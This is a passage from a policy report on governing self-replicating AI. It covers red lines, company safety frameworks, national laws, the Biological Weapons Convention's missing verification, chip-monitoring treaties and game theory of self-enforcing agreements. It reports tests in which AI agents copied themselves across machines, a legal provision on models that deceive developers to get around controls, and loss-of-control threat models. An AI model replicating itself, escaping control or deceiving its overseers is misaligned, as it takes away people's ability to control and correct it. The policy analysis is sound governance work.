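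Conditions for the pause were unusually good. The letter named particular experiments, and the few laboratories able to do them needed to publish their results, so a breach would have been hard to hide. The pause also lasted only seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines that institutions had to follow to receive its grants, and it relaxed them later as the work proved safer than people had feared. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost a senior post and federal funding after he treated two patients abroad with modified genes in 1980 without the required approval. The guidelines didn't bind private companies or secret weapons programmes.

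Gene drive researchers also tried to use the influence of funders. *Principles for Gene Drive Research* (Emerson and colleagues, 2017) lists what sponsors and supporters of the research should uphold, including safety, openness about data and thoughtful engagement with affected communities. A sponsor can easily check whether a grantee has published its data, but whether engagement is "thoughtful" is a matter of opinion. In the more specific *Core Commitments for Field Trials of Gene Drive Organisms* (Long and colleagues, 2020), more than 40 developers, ecologists and specialists in ethics and policy committed themselves to fair partnership with local people, evidence of safety, regulatory review, and plans for monitoring a trial and dealing with unwanted effects. Since no one is known to have released an engineered gene drive, neither document has yet been tested on anyone with a strong reason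 to ignore it. Funders also have no such influence over people without research grants, such as the New Zealand farmers who smuggled in the rabbit virus.

The effort to prevent mirror life began earlier in the technology's development. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria and that funders should refuse to pay for the attempt. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the following year. Researchers still disagree about how far the work should go, because individual mirror molecules could be useful as long-lasting drugs, but some of the machinery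 for producing them would also be a step towards a living mirror cell.

| Norm | Would others notice a breach? | Who could break it? | Likely cost to the offender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Usually, once the researchers published | A small number of laboratories | Reputation |
| No gene drive release without safeguards | Probably, by testing wild animals | Many genetics laboratories | Funding and permits |
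| No mirror bacteria | Probably, because the work would take years | Nobody yet | Funding and reputation |
| No publication of dangerous weights | Immediately | Any company with such a model, or a thief | Little so far |
| No release of self-replicating agents | Often not | Anyone with a capable open-weight model | Prosecution, if caught |

A norm can survive a breach if the breach doesn't make the next one easier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, which most of the field considered irresponsible. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. Any imitator would have needed a clinic, patients and considerable skill. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, everyone else can get the model without having to develop it.

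### Red lines for self-replication

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that a system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the signatories presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. Their response was not a binding commitment.

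The word "able" makes this a limit on what systems can do, whether or not they do it. Models exceeded that limit within nine months, when the Fudan team's agents copied themselves after a single instruction and without further help. The signatories had no penalty to impose, and Alibaba and Meta couldn't have taken back the weights they had already published.

IDAIS proposed ways to enforce its red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, and countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit approved their rules. Market access is a real incentive for companies that sell a service, but it matters less to groups that give models away and not at all to criminals.

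The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, has broader support. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Even if governments followed its timetable, they would end the year with only a UN resolution or a ministerial statement inviting negotiations for a binding treaty.

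One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it collect signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on what to ban. Z.ai, one of more than 90 organisations that signed, also publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete every stage of Anthropic's eight-device test. The call doesn't ask signatories to stop publishing such models, so Z.ai has not broken a promise.

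"Authorization" also needs a definition. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly speaks of "unauthorized self-replication", but a criminal who orders an agent to spread has explicitly authorized it. In Palisade's tests, too, people told the agents what to do. The Beijing wording avoids this problem by also requiring human assistance, but it would forbid a useful agent that starts extra copies of itself on its owner's servers when demand rises. A rule that required permission from the owner of each machine would permit that agent and forbid the hijacking. Investigators could also check compliance more easily, by asking the owner.

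*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed at a meeting in May 2026. The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. The paper treats autonomous replication as an early warning of losing control of AI, and reports credible fears that some systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It also says that replication tests so far give evidence about component skills, not about whether current systems could escape control altogether.

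Their document calls itself "not a policy document" and forbids nothing. It lists defining clear, workable red lines as a task for researchers, more than two years after the Beijing meeting proposed some. The delay has both political and technical causes. The technical difficulty is that replication consists of ordinary skills, so any line has to specify how well a model must perform, against what sort of target and with how much help. Meanwhile, the Beijing series has turned to more immediate dangers. Its London declaration gives priority to cyberattacks and biological misuse and lists loss of control among the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

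### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what they changed

Companies can set more exact rules for their own models. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of if-then commitments, which required specified safeguards for any model that reached a specified level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Early signs of an ability to replicate were among the triggers for ASL-3, the stronger set of protections that Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.

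Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert between two and eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic aimed to have them ready or nearly ready by then. It said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that replication skills at that level "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". It still wanted to anticipate the danger of a model that earned money and spent it on running copies of itself in operations that were hard to shut down.

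The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, Air and colleagues report. The thresholds in the policy as revised in July (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and the automation of research. The reasons Anthropic gave when it announced the rewrite (2026) were general and had little to do with replication. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

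Critics had objected to the 2024 changes. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complains that "practically nothing is predefined" any more, including Anthropic's response to a worrying result. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the older policy aimed at containment, which covers both a model removing its own weights and a thief stealing them, whereas the new one dealt only with security. Anthropic's review of the policy's first year, on its policy history page (2026), acknowledges that the company replaced the tasks in its autonomy test before changing the policy. Anthropic judged that the new tasks were better and the risk was minimal. It may be right about both, but a threshold is a weaker promise if the company can revise the test on its own.

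Dropping the trigger has made little difference to Anthropic's own models. The company adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because of concern about biological and chemical weapons, and these also make it harder for anyone, including a model, to remove the weights. But dropping the trigger weakens the norm, because Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its policy, which no longer includes a commitment to act when a model reaches a given level of replication skill.

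OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had tracked autonomous replication as a danger that required safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved it to a research category for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI still studies the abilities in the research category, but Air and colleagues point out that the results no longer determine whether it may release a model.

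A risk that fails any of the five tests is excluded. Replication now meets most of them fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench in the same month as OpenAI's framework, and Palisade has since measured the whole process against weak targets. Severity is harder to establish, because a thousand copies of a harmless model might only waste electricity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a company can't "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". This objection is strong when an act can't be reversed, because nobody may be able to describe the harm in detail until the copies have spread. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is milder and welcomes the research categories.

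Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety, and will delay if necessary. A norm is most needed when three companies are close together and one is careless, but neither promise requires Anthropic to delay then, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

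Conditional promises can still help a company that would like to be careful but fears losing its position. It can promise to hold back if its competitors do, and it gives up nothing if they refuse. If enough competitors made the same promise and could see that the others were keeping it, they could all slow down without any of them having to go first.

Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI cover only their own models, most of which never leave their servers. The models that can already copy themselves in tests have public weights. Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai could usefully pledge to test each model for self-replication before publishing it, and to withhold the weights if it scores above a stated threshold. The closest example so far is from Moonshot, which removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published how much this reduced the model's performance.

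### What national laws require

Voluntary policies have also shaped legislation. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in the European Union, California and New York, which require developers to have such frameworks and, in some cases, to publish them. These newer laws deal mainly with what developers do before anyone releases a replicator, but other laws already cover the person who releases one. An American court convicted Robert Morris in 1990 for releasing one of the first internet worms. Breaking into a computer to install an AI model is a crime in most countries, whether or not the model then spreads.

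| Rules | Main scope | Replication and loss of control | Stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Developers must assess and reduce the risk, and the Code names self-replication | Protection against outsiders, insiders and the model itself, and a report within five days |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on companies with revenue above 500 million dollars | A published plan, and reports of loss of control that causes death or injury | Published security practices, and reports of theft that leads to death or injury |
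| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California, but with reports due within 72 hours |
| Chinese rules and guidance | Mainly services offered to the public in China | An official framework lists self-replication as a risk but is advisory | General cybersecurity law |

The European rules go furthest. The preamble to the AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that developers should consider. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with the Act. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, the Code exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than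 one whose weights are already public. Every new open release therefore lowers the standard for other developers, as it does when releases are judged by marginal risk.

California's reporting duty applies too late to give much warning. Developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights until it has hurt someone, though defenders could use the time before then to secure machines. The law does require a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have required developers to report theft or "escape" of the weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

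China's main committee for AI and cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a safety framework in September 2024 that lists self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a later statement in which the committee sees a "self-accelerating trend" towards AI that improves itself. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it has a reason to emphasise such signs. Still, the statements show that Chinese officials recognise the problem. But China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, deal mostly with the content of public services, and Chinese companies continue to publish some of the most capable open-weight models.

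Thresholds based on training identify the developers of the most powerful models reasonably well, but they also miss small models, and being small helps a model replicate. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 620 trillion to reach the Californian one. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test, would fall below both thresholds if Alibaba used a similar amount to train it, although this estimate leaves out later stages of training. The Commission could still designate such a model.

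None of these laws bans publishing a model because it can replicate itself. They require developers to consider the danger, describe their precautions and report certain failures, which makes breaches of a norm easier to see and more expensive. A developer that honestly describes weak precautions may still comply fully with the Californian law.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government stopped two hosted models without a law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls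 the result a licensing system in practice. Whatever its legal merits, the withdrawal order worked because Anthropic is an American company and controls the servers its models run on. The order was also reversible, so if it was a mistake, customers lost access for less than three weeks.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that July. The Commerce Department could have tried to withdraw the model by ordering American websites to stop offering the file and American cloud companies to stop running it. Those orders would have made the model harder to get and more expensive to run at scale. But like Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA, they would not have removed existing copies, and foreign sites could have kept distributing the file. Export controls are poorly suited to withdrawing a model because American rules generally don't cover published information. When the Biden administration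 drafted controls on model weights in January 2025, it exempted open ones, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, a power similar to those in product safety law. Car recalls work because the carmaker can trace most owners, and the owners want the fault fixed. The publisher of an open-weight model has no list of the people who downloaded it, and some of them may want the ability that prompted the recall. An order to stop an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. The American framework of June 2026 would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, but only if the developer agrees to take part.

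## Treaties and verification: the Biological Weapons Convention and AI

A government can forbid publication of a dangerous model only on its own territory, so keeping its weights from spreading would take an agreement among many governments. The Biological Weapons Convention is an existing treaty on weapons that can copy themselves. Almost every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

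### What the Convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, so countries could still make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned those activities too. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), quotes the treaty's central rule, which forbids members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The Convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

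The Convention's ban depends on purpose and doesn't list forbidden organisms, so it also covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a country that stored tonnes of it would have no peaceful explanation. Judging by purpose also makes a breach hard to prove, because someone who found the anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

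Members must destroy any biological weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use. They must not help anyone else acquire such weapons and must take measures at home to prevent it. The Convention has 189 members, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), by its small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the proposal failed.

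### How the verification gap opened

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use, so Western governments preferred a ban they couldn't verify to no ban.

The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments couldn't prove otherwise. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain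 in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, treats the case as evidence that the Convention relied too much on self-reporting by its members.

In 1991 members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group assessed 21 measures, including satellite images, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring of a site. It concluded in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. For instance, inspectors could use declarations to identify sites to visit, then take samples if a site's equipment didn't fit its declared purpose.

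Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them, and would have created a permanent organisation to investigate suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection was partly right, because a visit to a declared laboratory reveals little about an undeclared one. But the rejection left the convention without any inspections.

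They still had the yearly declarations they had agreed on in 1986, which cover topics such as laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the Convention's meetings, counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2024 figure was a record, but about 40 per cent of members still filed nothing. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, add that many declarations may be incomplete or inaccurate, that hardly anyone analyses them, and that members keep many from the public. A country with a secret programme can also leave it out, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s. The secretariat that collects the declarations has four staff, whereas the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has about 500.

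### The working group and the American AI proposal

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but failed to agree on a report, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the next annual meeting. By the end of another session in August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, including almost all the remaining paragraphs on what verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

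That percentage may overstate how close they were to agreement. Any country can block the report, and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes continuing disputes between countries that want easier access to biological materials and technology and countries that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The group had one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

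The draft under discussion in December 2025 proposed another working group to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. Even if states adopted the whole draft, it would not create an inspectorate, and inspections would remain years away.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised many specialists because the United States had opposed binding verification for more than two decades. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urges other members to use the political opening, even though AI alone could not solve the verification problem.

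The proposal led to little over the following months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a regular observer of the Convention's meetings, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on it. The United States did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, whose flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. In a speech, Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and detect outbreaks early. He mentioned verification measures again only at the end, without connecting them to AI. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 American delegates were still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification.

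AI could still help compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, it can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to. No such regime exists now, so nobody would have the right to inspect a laboratory that software flagged as suspicious.

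### A working norm or false assurance

Defenders of the Convention point out that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many experts had feared. CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit. No government now claims a right to have such weapons, and a scientist asked to work on them would know it was illegal. But governments also had other reasons to avoid these weapons, which are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. Nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty.

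Critics argue that a ban without checks gives false assurance. Fluegel calls the Convention a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings", and the Soviet programme showed how little such an agreement could restrain a determined government. The lack of checks also prevented honest members from proving that they were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. Earlier visits might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme.

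The Convention may well have restrained most countries, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which was determined to cheat. A similar failure would be worse with AI weights, because one published copy of a model's weights is enough to supply everyone, whereas the Soviet programme, though enormous, did not give every other country a biological arsenal.

### Five obstacles, and how far AI shares them

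A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify partly because a laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. A large AI training run is much easier to find, but a model running on a few chips in an office can be even harder to find than a laboratory.

Another obstacle is dual use, meaning that the same thing has peaceful and hostile uses. Fluegel reports that some experts now think true verification of the Convention may be impossible, because the equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons. AI models are at least as ambiguous, since an AI agent replicates with much the same skills it uses for office work. Under the Convention's test, investigators can also measure quantity, because a very large amount of a dangerous biological agent is suspicious in itself. They can't infer a model owner's purpose from the quantity of weights, because one copy is enough for any purpose.

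A country that destroys its biological stockpile can grow another from a small sample. It still needs time and a production plant, so destroying the stockpile at least delays rearmament. Deleting a model's weights causes no such delay if a hidden copy remains, because the copy works as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable chips.

Drug companies feared that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets. Chemical companies had similar fears, but they helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system, and inspectors have visited their plants since the treaty took effect in 1997. Inspectors and owners can agree on what a visit will cover, and owners can hide unrelated equipment. AI companies could likewise let inspectors count chips and measure power use without showing them any model weights. Giving inspectors access to the weights would increase the number of people who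 could leak them.

The chemical treaty suggests that inspections are possible despite dual use and commercial secrecy if governments want them, so lack of political will explains much of the gap in the biological treaty. Governments have been no more willing to bind themselves on AI. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, most countries favoured negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement on the use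 of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

Lewis may be right about the present, but governments have changed their minds about inspections before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. START I let each side keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race towards catastrophe.

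### Proving that a model is gone

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model "an unsolved problem". If a government promises its rivals that it will delete a model it has trained and judged too dangerous, inspectors can watch technicians wipe the disks, but they also need to know that nobody has kept any of the many copies that training leaves behind. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof training records might not prove this, because the developer controls the hardware and could extract the weights in ways the records don't capture. Monitoring that begins after training also can't detect copies taken earlier.

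A partial solution exists for individual machines. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a way for a device to prove that it had erased its memory. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then checks that the device can return the data. If it can, it has no room left for anything else. This could prove that a particular server no longer holds a model, but not that the owner has no copy on a disk in another building.

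Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the material they track is scarce and measurable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Making either takes large, specialised plants. The material can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can compare how much a country has produced with how much it still has.

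South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. IAEA inspectors compared the production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. Inspectors could not check for copies of model weights this way, because copying them doesn't use up any material.

Nuclear verification can also fail. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but the IAEA could only report this to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Inspections depend on continued consent. Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, inspectors who can count most of a scarce material make cheating slow, expensive and risky.

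### A treaty built on counting chips

Advanced AI chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because only a few factories can make them and each chip can be in only one place. In 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a treaty that relies on both facts. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and move any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored data centres.

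Monitoring would begin at factories, where inspectors would record new chips and check that they went only to approved data centres. Governments would also have to find chips already in use, with help from sales records, satellite images and electricity data. Inside the data centres, monitors would check whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Barnett suggests that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off, though governments would lose the benefits of using the chips.

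Training a model is easier to detect than running one because it uses many more chips. Suppose a country has a million chips, and an inspector can tell from a chip's records what it has been doing. If 10,000 of the chips took part in a forbidden training run, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If someone ran a forbidden model on only 16 chips, the same check would find one about 0.5 per cent of the time. The inspector would need to check about 170,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding that model.

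This assumes that the inspector can see every chip and trust its records. Smugglers have already moved chips across borders without proper records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres. Barnett says chip-monitoring technology also needs to advance beyond prototypes before it could withstand a government's attempts at deception.

The limit on training would also have to fall as methods improved. At the lowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, developers each year need a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same level of ability. After four years, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would take 81 times as many operations to train today. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research, and inspectors might interview researchers about their work. Governments may find these measures harder to accept than a count of chips,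 and research that involves no large training run would be harder to detect.

The proposed treaty would prevent some uncontrolled copying, but it would miss much of it.

| Activity | Would the treaty stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| Training a more capable model in a large data centre | Probably |
| Running an open-weight model that already exists | No, the treaty would permit it |
| Copying a weights file from one disk to another | No, because this needs no AI chips |
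| Running a model on a few chips below the size limit | No |
| Replication across household devices | No |
| Running a model on smuggled or secret military chips | Only if somebody found the chips |

Even a very large model could run on a group of chips below the limit. A few newer chips with large memories can hold all of Kimi K3 and still have less computing power than 16 H100s. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more universities, small companies and individuals.

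The treaty would do more to prevent developers from creating models that are better at copying themselves. If Alibaba used as much text to train Qwen3.6-27B as it did for its Qwen3 models, the training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly six times the proposed limit, so the treaty could have prevented Alibaba from creating this model, which later copied itself in Palisade's test.

Barnett adds that if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even very small groups of chips, and either detect forbidden uses or check that each chip ran only approved models.

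### Agreements that enforce themselves

Inspectors can report a breach, but without a central enforcer, governments still need a reason to comply. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Members of such an agreement comply out of self-interest.

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree not to train models above a certain level. Each can keep the agreement or break it. The invented figures below are the yearly benefits to each country, with A's listed first.

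| | B keeps it | B breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps it | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agreement lasted only a year, both countries would break it. By breaking it, A would get 5 instead of 3 if B kept it, and 1 instead of 0 if B broke it too. B would face the same choice, so both would end up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had kept the agreement.

A longer agreement can enforce itself if each country can see what the other does. Over ten years, countries A and B get 30 each if both keep the agreement. If A openly breaks it in the first year, B will stop keeping it from the second year on. A then gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. B can punish A without a court or a world government, because B also does better by breaking the agreement once A has broken it. A fixed end date would tempt both countries to cheat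 in the final year, so it helps that the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

Secret cheating changes the result. If A can hide its breach for n years, it gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in each of the rest:

5n + (10 − n) = 10 + 4n

A gets 30 by keeping the agreement. By cheating, it gets 18 if it hides the breach for two years, 30 if it hides it for five, and 50 if it hides it for all ten. A therefore does better by cheating if it can expect to hide the breach for more than five years. B can make the same calculation, and if both cheat in secret for all ten years, each gets only 10.

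The Soviet Union hid the extent of its biological weapons programme for about 14 years after the Convention took effect. Inspectors who could count chips might notice a huge training run within months, so an agreement on training could be self-enforcing. A promise to delete a model would be much weaker, because a country could keep a hidden copy for decades. If a country published the weights, the other would know at once, but it could not undo the release by breaking the agreement in return.

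The example assumes that a country gains by cheating alone. It might not gain from releasing self-replicating agents that nobody could control, since they would attack its own computers too. If this reduced the benefit of cheating alone from 5 to 2, each country would do better to keep the agreement as long as it expected the other to, even if nobody could detect a breach. An agreement never to release such agents is therefore more likely to hold than a limit on training, which requires governments to give up something they want.

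Governments can still misjudge what they can control. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine around the world and also hit Russian companies. An agreement between governments also wouldn't directly bind criminals or private companies, so, like the Biological Weapons Convention, it would have to require each member to ban the same acts at home and enforce the ban.

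Members can also use trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, and Scott Barrett considers this an important reason for its success. Countries that make AI chips could similarly sell them only to members of an AI treaty. A country that left would find it harder to train competitive models as its chips aged, but it could still run and copy every model it had already downloaded.
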